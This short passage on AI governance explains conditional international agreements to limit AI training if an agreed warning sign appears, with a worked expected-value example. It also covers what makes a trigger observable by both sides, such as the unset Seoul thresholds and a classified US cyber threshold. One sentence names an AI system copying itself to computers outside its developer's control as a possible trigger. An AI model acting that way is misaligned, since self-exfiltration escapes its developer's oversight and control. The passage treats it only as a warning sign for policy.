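Governments that disagree about the future can also sign a conditional promise, such as agreeing now to limit training if a particular warning sign appears. Suppose a sceptical government thinks there is a 5% chance of seeing the sign and would lose 40 from the limit. It expects to lose only 2 by signing. A worried government that puts the chance at 50% and would gain 150 expects to gain 75. This bargain becomes easier to reach as their beliefs get further apart.

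The risk thresholds that governments planned in Seoul but never set could have served as triggers of this kind. A trigger would have to be something both sides could observe and neither could easily redefine, such as an AI system copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. A classified threshold like the one the United States uses for cyber abilities would not work, because China could not tell when an American model had crossed it. The trigger would also have to come early enough to leave time for a response, which the scientists who advise governments cannot yet promise.
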